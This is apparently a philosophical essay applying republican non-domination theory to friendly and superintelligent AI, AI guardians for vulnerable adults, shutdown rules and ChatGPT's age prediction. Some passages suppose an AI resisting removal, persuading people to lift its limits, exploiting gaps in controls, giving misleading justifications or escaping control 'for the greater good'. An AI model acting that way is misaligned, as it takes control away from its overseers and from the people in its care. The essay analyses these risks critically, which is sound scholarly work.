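A more modest AI might ask people what they want and then carry out their decisions, serving as what Sparrow calls an executive rather than a legislature. He grants this some merit, because people can use AI as a tool for their own goals. But he thinks power is compatible with liberty only when it is "hostage to reason", which means that those in power must listen to reasons and justify their actions in terms that citizens accept, and that citizens must be able to stop them when the justification fails, in the last resort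 by overthrowing the government. Consultation meets only the first requirement. A friendly AI might be an excellent listener, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could outwit any attempt to limit its power.

Consultation is also less useful if the AI can influence what people want, because asking them what they want would not reveal that it had done so. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) uses people's treatment of animals as a model for how a superintelligence might treat people, and warns that it could "domesticate" them by manipulating their preferences or restricting their autonomy. The paper proposes a test that an AI would pass by recognising this danger and avoiding it. An AI that passed would be a better master than one that failed, but people would still depend on its good character.

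Engineers might try to guarantee that the AI never turned against people by giving it a desire to serve them and no desire to change its own motives. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions about liberty to their limits. He still thinks the AI would dominate people, because it could destroy them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, presumably because it was designed so that it could never want to.

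This comes close to Pettit's exception for a powerful person who is disabled by something like a deep neurosis. Sparrow is not sure that a machine with such limits on its desires would count as an agent, or as genuinely intelligent, and he doubts that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. He also fears that making its motives permanent would make its idea of what is good for people permanent too, and that this idea might differ from theirs. This last worry matters most for custodial power, because an AI that could never act against people's interests, as it understood them, could still refuse to let anyone smoke. To leave adults free, it would have to be unable to overrule their decisions about their own lives, which is a much stronger limit than being unable to harm them.

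Sparrow allows that people should perhaps agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, though he calls the prospect a threat rather than a promise and says the benefits would have to be "spectacular indeed". A cure for cancer would be spectacular, but finding one does not require authority over the patients. By the standard that applied to parents, people should accept a dominating AI only for something they need and could not get from a less powerful one. Sparrow himself advises people to reconsider doing AI research at all if it might really lead to superintelligence.

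### Luck's parallel with God

Morgan Luck is prepared to accept that a friendly AI would dominate people, but he doubts that this would be so bad. He thinks the question matters because, if even the best outcome is a bad life as an AI's pet, people can reject superintelligence without working out the odds of anything worse. Similarly, people board planes despite the risk of a crash because they will probably arrive safely, but nobody would board if the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived. But Luck also quotes Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that people want to be "the family pet".

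On Luck's reading, Sparrow argues that people should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, so they should not want one to exist. Luck then applies the argument to God, using the philosopher Richard Swinburne's conception of God as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such a being must also be perfectly good. God could interfere in anybody's choices, even if he never does. He might listen to people, but they could not overthrow him or look him in the eye as equals. If Sparrow's argument works, people should also want God not to exist. Luck expects this to trouble anyone who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one.

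The parallel also suggests that a machine with fixed motives could be an agent. A perfectly good God cannot want to do anything immoral, yet people do not usually deny that God is an agent. Most people cannot form a desire to torture a child for fun, and they are agents too. This is a good answer to Sparrow's doubt about agency, but it does not show that anyone could build such a machine.

Luck also finds some support in Pettit, who wondered in *Republicanism* whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described. But Pettit was worried that ordinary people might not live up to republican institutions, not suggesting that they hand those institutions over to something better. Luck admits that Pettit's remark may be rhetorical.

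Luck's parallel with God tests the republican objection on its own, because nobody has to fear that a perfect being will change. Republicans could accept that the existence of God or a perfect AI would be bad for human freedom and still think it might be good for other reasons. But God is perfectly good by definition, whereas engineers would have to judge their AI's goodness from evidence that might mislead them. Building the AI could also put other people at risk, unlike merely hoping that God exists.

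### Two imagined futures

Luck next compares two futures. In both, humanity uses a friendly AI to develop technologies that gradually make people decadent and fearful. To protect their luxuries, they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI cannot act against humanity's interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against those interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack.

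Luck thinks the second future is better, even though its AI dominates people. He concludes that people should want to be optimally rather than maximally free, meaning as free as they can be while something more powerful can still interfere for the right reasons. He doesn't think every wrong would justify interference. An AI should stop a parent who burns a child with a cigarette, but not one who scolds a child slightly too harshly.

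In all these cases the AI protects somebody else, as a police officer would, whether it is saving the aliens or the burned child. A guardian makes decisions about people's own lives for their own good, and Luck's futures contain no example of that. One can agree that an AI should prevent a massacre and still deny that it may decide whom Tess visits on Saturdays. Republicans also want somebody to be able to hold the police to account, and in the second future nobody can hold the AI to account. The AI might also have prevented the attack by refusing to help with it, which would have required much less power.

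Optimal freedom also leaves the AI to judge which reasons are right. A kindly master could tell his slaves that they were optimally free, since he gave them as much latitude as he could while keeping the power to intervene when he ought to. Luck would answer that only the right kind of agent may hold such power, but he says he is not particularly confident that a friendly AI would be that kind of agent.

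### From parents to machines

Luck supports his idea of optimal freedom with Gheaus's argument that parents should keep some dominating power over their children. He uses it only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He grants that children's mental abilities make them vulnerable in ways that adults are not, so benevolent domination of children may be permissible even if benevolent domination of adults is not.

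Gheaus's reasons, however, do not extend to an AI that looks after adults. She wants to protect children's closeness to their parents from constant monitoring, but Tess at forty does not need to be close to the machine that runs the trains, so engineers could inspect its records every hour without damaging a relationship she needs. Adults also have an authority over their own lives that small children lack.

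Gheaus's objection to the monopoly of care counts against a friendly AI. A superintelligence that looked after everybody would have a complete monopoly, because nobody could get away from it the way a child can get away from her parents by staying with an aunt for the night.

Luck also goes further than Gheaus, who regards even justified domination as regrettable. Luck claims that if a friendly AI turned out to be bad, the loss of freedom would not be what made it bad, provided the AI was the right kind of agent. Sparrow is closer to Gheaus than Luck is, because he treats giving up freedom as a loss that people might sometimes have to accept.

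Another argument, which Luck mentions but does not make himself, is that adults might be like children compared with a superintelligence, and so too immature to govern themselves. But being less able than someone else does not make a person unable to manage. Parents must stop deciding for a child once she can run her own life, even if they are still cleverer than she is. If being cleverer were enough to justify authority, any brilliant person could take charge of a less gifted neighbour.

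The argument would be harder to dismiss if AI made the world so complicated that ordinary adults could no longer understand their own contracts or medical choices. But then the AI would have created the incapacity that was supposed to justify its power, as Kant accused human guardians of doing. Adults in that position would be entitled to help understanding their choices before anyone called them incapable.

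### Hinton's AI mothers

At the Ai4 industry conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". Egan, in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, reports that Hinton expects attempts to keep AI submissive to fail, because it will be much smarter than people and will find ways round their controls. The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". He said he did not know how to build an AI with maternal instincts but thought researchers had to work on it.

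Hinton wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants. *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) quotes him explaining that people can fire an assistant but "you can't fire your mother". To a republican, that is what is wrong with the idea, because a mother whom people cannot dismiss is like a guardian for life, while an assistant is like a helper in supported decision-making. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI*, one of Hinton's slides describes an AI that wants people to realise "their full but rather limited potential", whereas human mothers usually expect their children to catch up with them.

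Hinton would presumably answer that people won't be able to fire a superintelligent assistant either, so it had better care about them. He also says that only caring AIs could protect people from rogue ones. This is the best reason so far for accepting a dominating AI, because a weaker machine might be unable to protect them. But it only justifies an AI that defends people, not one that decides how they should live. People could also decide not to build superintelligence, as Sparrow would prefer, and BetaKit reports that Hinton himself has joined a call to ban its development.

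Two other speakers at the conference disagreed with Hinton. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist, told CNN that he had framed the issue the wrong way. She wants AI that preserves human agency, and said that nobody should have to give up their dignity. Emmett Shear, who runs the AI company Softmax, would rather build collaborative relationships between people and AI than try to instil human values in it. Li's objection is close to the republican one, but she describes AI as a tool that people can use responsibly, whereas Hinton doubts that they will stay in control of it.

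Boran calls the proposal sexist, because it treats care as feminine and self-sacrifice as natural in women, and she asks for governance and accountability instead. She also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal care in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. A machine could at best simulate caring, she says, and might stop when its incentives changed. Even if engineers got the maternal instinct exactly right, republicans would object that a devoted machine could still be a despot, as Wollstonecraft saw that devoted parents can be.

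Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* that Hinton also expects most AI mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct. This is weaker than the guarantee Sparrow considers, because "most" allows exceptions.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, studies whether care can last in a small simulated world, with the AI in the role of the child. People get thirsty, and the AI can bring them water or carry on with a task that earns it a reward. Some of the water is poisoned. A "mother" network teaches the AI which actions are acceptable and then leaves. A veto then blocks any action below a set level of acceptability, provided another action reaches that level, however large the reward becomes. Across 486 test episodes in this world and a second one, where the AI had to avoid saying harmful things, the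 protected networks caused no avoidable harm. But Balogh does not show in general whether an AI that could remove this mechanism would choose to keep it.

Balogh's veto forces the AI to serve certain interests, so people do not have to rely on its goodwill. On an interest account of arbitrary power, this improves on a kindly master. On the control account, it is not enough, because the designer decides what counts as harm before the AI learns anything. The thirsty people can ask for water but cannot change that definition.

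### Does a baby control its mother?

A baby can get her mother out of bed by crying, but she does not control her mother in Pettit's sense. Unlike Andrea, who set the terms on which Bob kept the key to her alcohol cupboard, the baby sets no terms for her mother's care. The mother comes because she loves the baby, and if she stopped coming, the baby could only cry louder. The baby has about as much control as the slave who learned to keep on his master's good side. Pettit also points out that a stronger party cannot end its domination of a weaker one simply by refusing to use its power, so it makes no difference if the mother always gives in.

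Babies are better protected than this suggests, but mostly by other adults. Hinton mentions that mothers face social pressure to care for their babies. Relatives, neighbours and doctors may notice if a mother neglects her child, and a court can take the child away. These people are at least as powerful as the mother. A superintelligent AI in the mother's role would have no need to fear the disapproval of the humans around it.

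A baby also has much less freedom to lose than an adult, because a newborn can make hardly any choices for anyone to dominate and an adult can make thousands. Hinton models AI's care of adults on the human relationship in which complete dependence takes the least freedom from the weaker party.

### Who would the master be?

Some critics of Hinton deny that AI is capable of caring about anyone. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, reports the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's reply that researchers are creating "interactive fiction" that predicts the language of real beings, rather than beings themselves. If so, it may seem odd to call an AI anybody's master. Kolodny's rival theory would rule this out even if Marcus were wrong, because he thinks only natural persons can subordinate one another.

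Pettit's definition is less restrictive. It requires an agent that can interfere at will, which can be a group or an individual. A company can dominate its workers without having feelings of its own, so an AI that pursued goals and could change people's options might dominate them without being conscious.

If an AI is only a tool, whoever controls it holds the power. AI advisers that adapt to each user already raise this worry. Queloz's *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) argues that non-domination should take priority in designing them and that the public must be able to contest the norms they work by. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, quotes Queloz's warning that others could use such advisers to manipulate people where power is unequal. Lang replies that his own design, if honoured, should rule out interference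 by third parties, though a republican would ask who can make the companies honour it.

If Hinton is right that AIs are beings, people might dominate them too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that a human veto over an AI, usable at any time and for any reason, is a clear case of arbitrary power. The people who held it would dominate the AI if it were the kind of being that non-domination protects, which the paper leaves open. Sparrow likewise sees a profound tension between an AI's freedom and people's own. Republicans deal with such conflicts between humans by putting both sides under a law that neither can override, but a superintelligence might be able to override any law people made.

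### A guardian nobody can argue with

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that republican theory has always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. For example, central bankers know more about money than most legislators, but the legislators can watch the results, question the officials and change the bank's mandate. Republicans try to reform institutions that dominate people, but Rost thinks this approach fails with a superintelligence because the gap in ability is itself the source of domination. A legal right to override the AI would do little for people who could not use it in practice, or who could not tell when the AI was acting arbitrarily.

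Superintelligence also weakens a familiar argument against guardians. The political scientist Robert Dahl objected to rule by a wise minority partly because no group had ever shown the knowledge and virtue it would need. A superintelligence might have the knowledge, so critics of its rule need another reason. Rost uses the philosopher David Estlund's point that being an expert does not make anyone the boss. Rost also considers fiduciary theories, which base authority on a duty to act in other people's interests and do not require those people to have chosen who holds it. These theories are the most favourable to rule by an AI, but they require that people be able to judge its performance and take the power back.

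Rost argues that standards drawn from democratic and republican thought give mixed results for existing institutions. Central banks, for example, largely meet the standard of accountability. This is Rost's reply to the suspicion that such standards were bound to condemn a superintelligent ruler.

Even so, Rost probably puts too much weight on intelligence. An AI could know more than people do without being able to stop them. One that only answered questions, for example, could not cancel Tess's train. A ward also doesn't need a mind like her guardian's to contest his decisions. A four-year-old can do it through a lawyer, who understands her father's reasons as well as he does. But no human lawyer could do the same for humanity, because the lawyer would understand the AI's reasons no better than other people do.

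## Could the safeguards used for guardians work for an AI?

No lawyer could hold a superintelligence to account, but people may put much less capable AIs in charge of their affairs. Courts already have ways of checking guardians who know more than their wards, and several of these safeguards could apply to such AIs.

Suppose Tess is forty and her father is in his seventies and getting forgetful. An AI pays his bills, orders his medicines and plans his week. It has most of the powers of a guardian, whether or not a court granted them.

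### What the AI may do, and for how long

Just as a guardian can be limited to particular decisions, an AI can be limited in what it can access. The father's bank could let the AI pay his landlord, the electricity company and the chemist, up to a fixed sum each month, and refuse everything else. In one way this is better than a limit on a human guardian, because the bank stops a forbidden payment before it happens, whereas a dishonest guardian may spend the money first and face a judge later.

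But limits can easily leave a gap. In ChatGPT, a parent can stop the code that a teenager's assistant runs from connecting to online services. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, that setting does not control search, plugins, apps or the built-in browser. Whoever sets the limits has to think of every route, and a more capable AI would need only one that they had missed. It could also persuade somebody to lift the limits, starting with the parent. The limits would therefore hold only if someone else enforced them and the AI could not persuade that person to lift them.

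Judges also look at evidence about a guardian before appointing one. An AI is more likely to get the role because the father accepts his bank's terms of service, or because a care home buys it for all its residents. When the company updates the model, the father in effect gets a new guardian whom nobody appointed. An accountable appointment would require a named person or company to answer in court for what the AI does, and a new approval whenever the model changes substantially. This safeguard has the advantage of applying before the AI has any power over him, but the people approving a very capable AI would have to tell whether it was trustworthy or only behaved well during testing.

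An end date is simple to arrange. The bank could cancel the AI's access every January unless someone independent renewed it, so nobody would have to outwit the AI for its access to lapse. But renewal could become a formality. After five years, perhaps nobody else knows which medicines he takes, and a capable AI that was trying to stay could make his affairs too complicated for anyone else to take over.

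### Finding out what it has done

Many guardians report once a year, but an AI can record every payment and the reason for it with almost no effort. However, the AI writes those reasons itself. A bank statement would show independently where the money went, but only the AI's own record would explain why it had stopped inviting the ward's brother to lunch, and a more capable AI could give reasons that satisfied any reader.

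Inspectors can examine more than a written report covers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes bringing in four outside organisations, including the evaluation group METR, to assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. The company has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing the results. These assessors resemble the investigators who report to a court on a guardianship, except that a court can send an investigator without the guardian's invitation. Work by METR in October 2026 and the UK AI Security Institute in December 2026 suggests that current ways of overseeing advanced models are limited and that some are weakening as the models improve.

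The father also needs an advocate who can read the records and complain on his behalf. Tess could do it, or a lawyer whom neither the bank nor the AI company pays. An advocate does not have to follow the AI's reasoning to notice that the father is behind with the rent or has stopped seeing his friends. To find subtler harm, the advocate might want an AI of her own, but it might miss the same things she did if it were less capable than the AI it was checking, and the father would need protection from it too if it were more capable.

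### Stopping it

A right to contest decisions is most useful if someone can pause them. The father or his advocate should be able to pause most decisions while a person reviews them, because a fortnight without his heart medicine, unlike a mistaken payment, cannot be reversed. This is one of the weaker safeguards against a very capable AI, which could talk him out of objecting by using its knowledge of what frightens him and when he is most tired.

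Removing the AI safely would take more than switching it off, because his bills would still be due on Friday. Somebody would have to take over and would need his records. Products do not always make this easy. If a parent turns off ChatGPT's health feature for a teenager, OpenAI deletes the synced health data, and turning the feature back on does not restore it. Deleting the data is sensible for privacy, but a person whose care depended on it would hesitate to turn off an AI that worked this way.

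A carer is easier to remove when there is more than one. One AI could handle the father's money and another his medicines, and Tess could know enough about both to manage for a month. The two AIs should come from different companies, since two apps with different names may run on the same model and make the same mistakes. Several superintelligences might offer no protection if they cooperated. The father could still stay with Tess while someone resolved a dispute with the AIs, but even she could not protect him from an AI that also controlled her own money and medicine.

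### What developers want their models to do

A very capable AI might be able to prevent its own removal, so it matters whether developers train their models to accept removal. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. Claude may object to Anthropic's decisions and refuse to take part in things it considers wrong, but it should not use deception or sabotage to stop Anthropic from correcting it, retraining it or shutting it down. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. If someone asks for help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy, and an AI that followed this rule would let a smoker keep his cigarettes.

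OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for how its models behave. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. Within these limits, models should help users pursue their own aims without steering them. Models should also not try to evade shutdown. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, as THE Journal reported in September 2026, puts human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

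These are good rules, but they describe how the AI should be disposed to act. Anthropic admits that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to its ideals. If an AI could resist shutdown but chooses not to, people are relying on its goodwill, as slaves rely on a kind master's. Republican theorists would put more trust in an off switch that works regardless of the AI's dispositions.

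They would also ask who can shut down the AI. Tess's father can cancel his subscription, but he cannot stop the company from changing the model, or from withdrawing it the week before his rent is due. The company's power to shut down the AI protects him from it, but because he depends on the AI, that power also lets the company interfere with his life.

### Who controls an obedient AI?

Sparrow and Luck ask whether a friendly AI would be people's master, but an obedient AI would be more like a master's overseer. Its maker could tell it to buy the father's medicines only from a pharmacy the maker owned. A government could tell it to report whom he met, or to withhold his pension if he went to a protest. Even if the AI were honest, careful and polite throughout, whoever could give it those orders would still dominate him.

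A human guardian might refuse such an order or tell a newspaper about it. Anthropic has a similar concern about whole societies, because people who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and AI could do their work. The company therefore wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

Allowing Claude to refuse instructions is better than requiring complete obedience, but Claude is not supposed to resist retraining, so Anthropic could train a version that did not refuse. If Claude were allowed to resist, it would have a power that nobody could check. Some people who work on AI safety would prefer models that simply follow instructions, because a model with long-term goals of its own might decide to escape human control for the greater good. Under either design, someone outside the company would still need to check the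 company.

Publishing the rules helps a little. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, credits Anthropic with being open even about uncomfortable matters, such as generally putting its own interests ahead of users'. That somewhat overstates the company's position. Anthropic wants Claude to consider legal, financial and reputational harm to the company but otherwise to give its interests no special weight when advising people, though Anthropic wrote that limit and can change it.

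In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposes that before changing the constitution, Anthropic always consult Amanda Askell, who led the work on it, and the latest Claude Opus model, and say publicly if it overrules either of them. This modest restriction would make it harder for Anthropic to change the constitution quietly. But Askell works for Anthropic and Claude is its product, so the people whose lives Claude might manage would still have no say.

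OpenAI says that control of AI should not be concentrated in the hands of a few, and it wants more people to have access to AI and to help shape it. Access alone does not spread control, since millions of people can use an AI whose rules one company writes. To be secure against the company, Tess's father would need a court that could order the company to restore his service, and he would need a right to take his records to a competitor. If a government ran the AI, the court would have to be independent of that government.

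### When software decides who is an adult

AI companies already use software to judge who should have an adult's freedom to use their products. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

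Parents who link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, or turn off features such as voice and image generation. This arrangement has several of the safeguards of a good guardianship. Parents have a fixed list of powers and cannot read the teenager's conversations. Either side can end the link at any time, and it ends when ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18.

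At fourteen, Tess could have ended her father's supervision of her chatbot, but not his authority over how she spent her Saturdays. OpenAI would have told him, and he could have taken away her phone. She could not have removed OpenAI's own restrictions, which apply to teenagers whether or not a parent is involved. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian, so a second adult could not have received safety alerts alongside him.

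OpenAI sends those alerts when trained reviewers find a serious concern, for example about self-harm. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Geoffrey Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families about technology. A tester posing as a thirteen-year-old spent fifteen minutes writing about cutting herself, and a tester on another account spent half an hour writing about suicide. No alert reached the linked parent in either case, or in conversations that lasted an hour. OpenAI warns that alerts may take a few hours to start working on newly linked accounts, which might explain some of the failures. But a parent who receives no alerts cannot tell whether the child is safe or the system has failed.

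ChatGPT estimates a user's age from signals such as the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use it, and how long they have had the account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that users whose age is uncertain get the restricted teenage version by default. The estimate can override the date of birth a user gave, and it can change, so someone who has used the adult version for years may be moved to the teenage one.

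ChatGPT's age-detection system makes mistakes in both directions. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in March 2026 that it had misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode. With the same signals, a stricter system would catch more teenagers but also misjudge more adults. Among 100 million adults, an error rate of 1 per cent would mean treating a million as children.

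### How an adult can contest it

Imagine that Tess, at forty, spends her evenings helping a neighbour's son with algebra, and ChatGPT concludes that she is a child. Her account stays open, but she gets more restrictions on topics such as graphic violence and dieting, and on romantic role-play. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* sets out what happens next:

1. OpenAI tells her about the change by email and in ChatGPT.
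2. She can ask Persona, an outside company, to verify her age. Depending on the country, she takes a live selfie, uploads a government identity document, or does both.
3. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only her date of birth or an estimated age.
4. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting her age.

If the check keeps failing, she can contact OpenAI's support staff. Verification is not available to every account, but OpenAI says that adults can use it at any time if a new prediction has moved them to the teenage version.

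In Italy, the age check is mandatory and has a deadline, and OpenAI deactivates the accounts of people who miss it. They can recover their accounts through a check run by another company, Stripe. But OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says this check does not change their age status, so an adult could recover her account and still be in the teenage version.

A mistake has worse consequences at Anthropic, which allows only adults to use Claude. Gizmodo reports that the company announced it would automatically deactivate accounts it suspected of belonging to minors. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, people who think a ban is wrong can appeal through a form, and the company's own safeguards team can investigate. In some American states, app stores have to check users' ages and share the result with developers. If a store wrongly reports that an adult is under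 18, Anthropic cannot correct the record, and the adult has to contact the store.

Tess could switch to another chatbot, while most wards cannot switch guardians. But Anthropic also uses Persona, so if Persona could not verify her for one company, it might not be able to verify her for the other.

In these cases, the company restricts the adult first and leaves her to prove her age afterwards, whereas a court normally hears evidence before it appoints a guardian. The company also gives adults less notice than it gives teenagers. In *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, OpenAI promises teenagers about a week's warning before it removes their protections. An adult placed under those protections gets an email when the change happens.

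OpenAI can reasonably reply that the restrictions do little harm to an adult, while their absence could greatly harm a child. That defence is fair for a chatbot that mostly answers questions, but it would be poor if the same software also controlled the adult's bank account.

Parental authority ends when a child turns eighteen, and a parent cannot delay that date. An age-prediction system that mistakes an adult for a minor can in effect delay it, or reimpose a minor's restrictions on someone who is forty. The adult can have the restrictions lifted by showing their face or passport, though some of the adults TechRadar describes see this as an invasion of privacy.

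A bank could use similar methods to look for dementia. Its software might classify Tess's father as no longer able to manage his money, based on the hours when he logged in and the questions he repeated, and restrict his account. He would find this much harder to contest than a mistake about his age, because no document proves that a person is still competent. He would need someone independent to assess him, and the bank should not restrict anything until that person had heard from him, except in an emergency.

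ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is a better model for this. Adult users can choose one person whom OpenAI may notify of a serious concern about suicide. A bank could similarly let Tess's father decide, while he still understood the choice, whether it should call Tess if his spending began to look strange.
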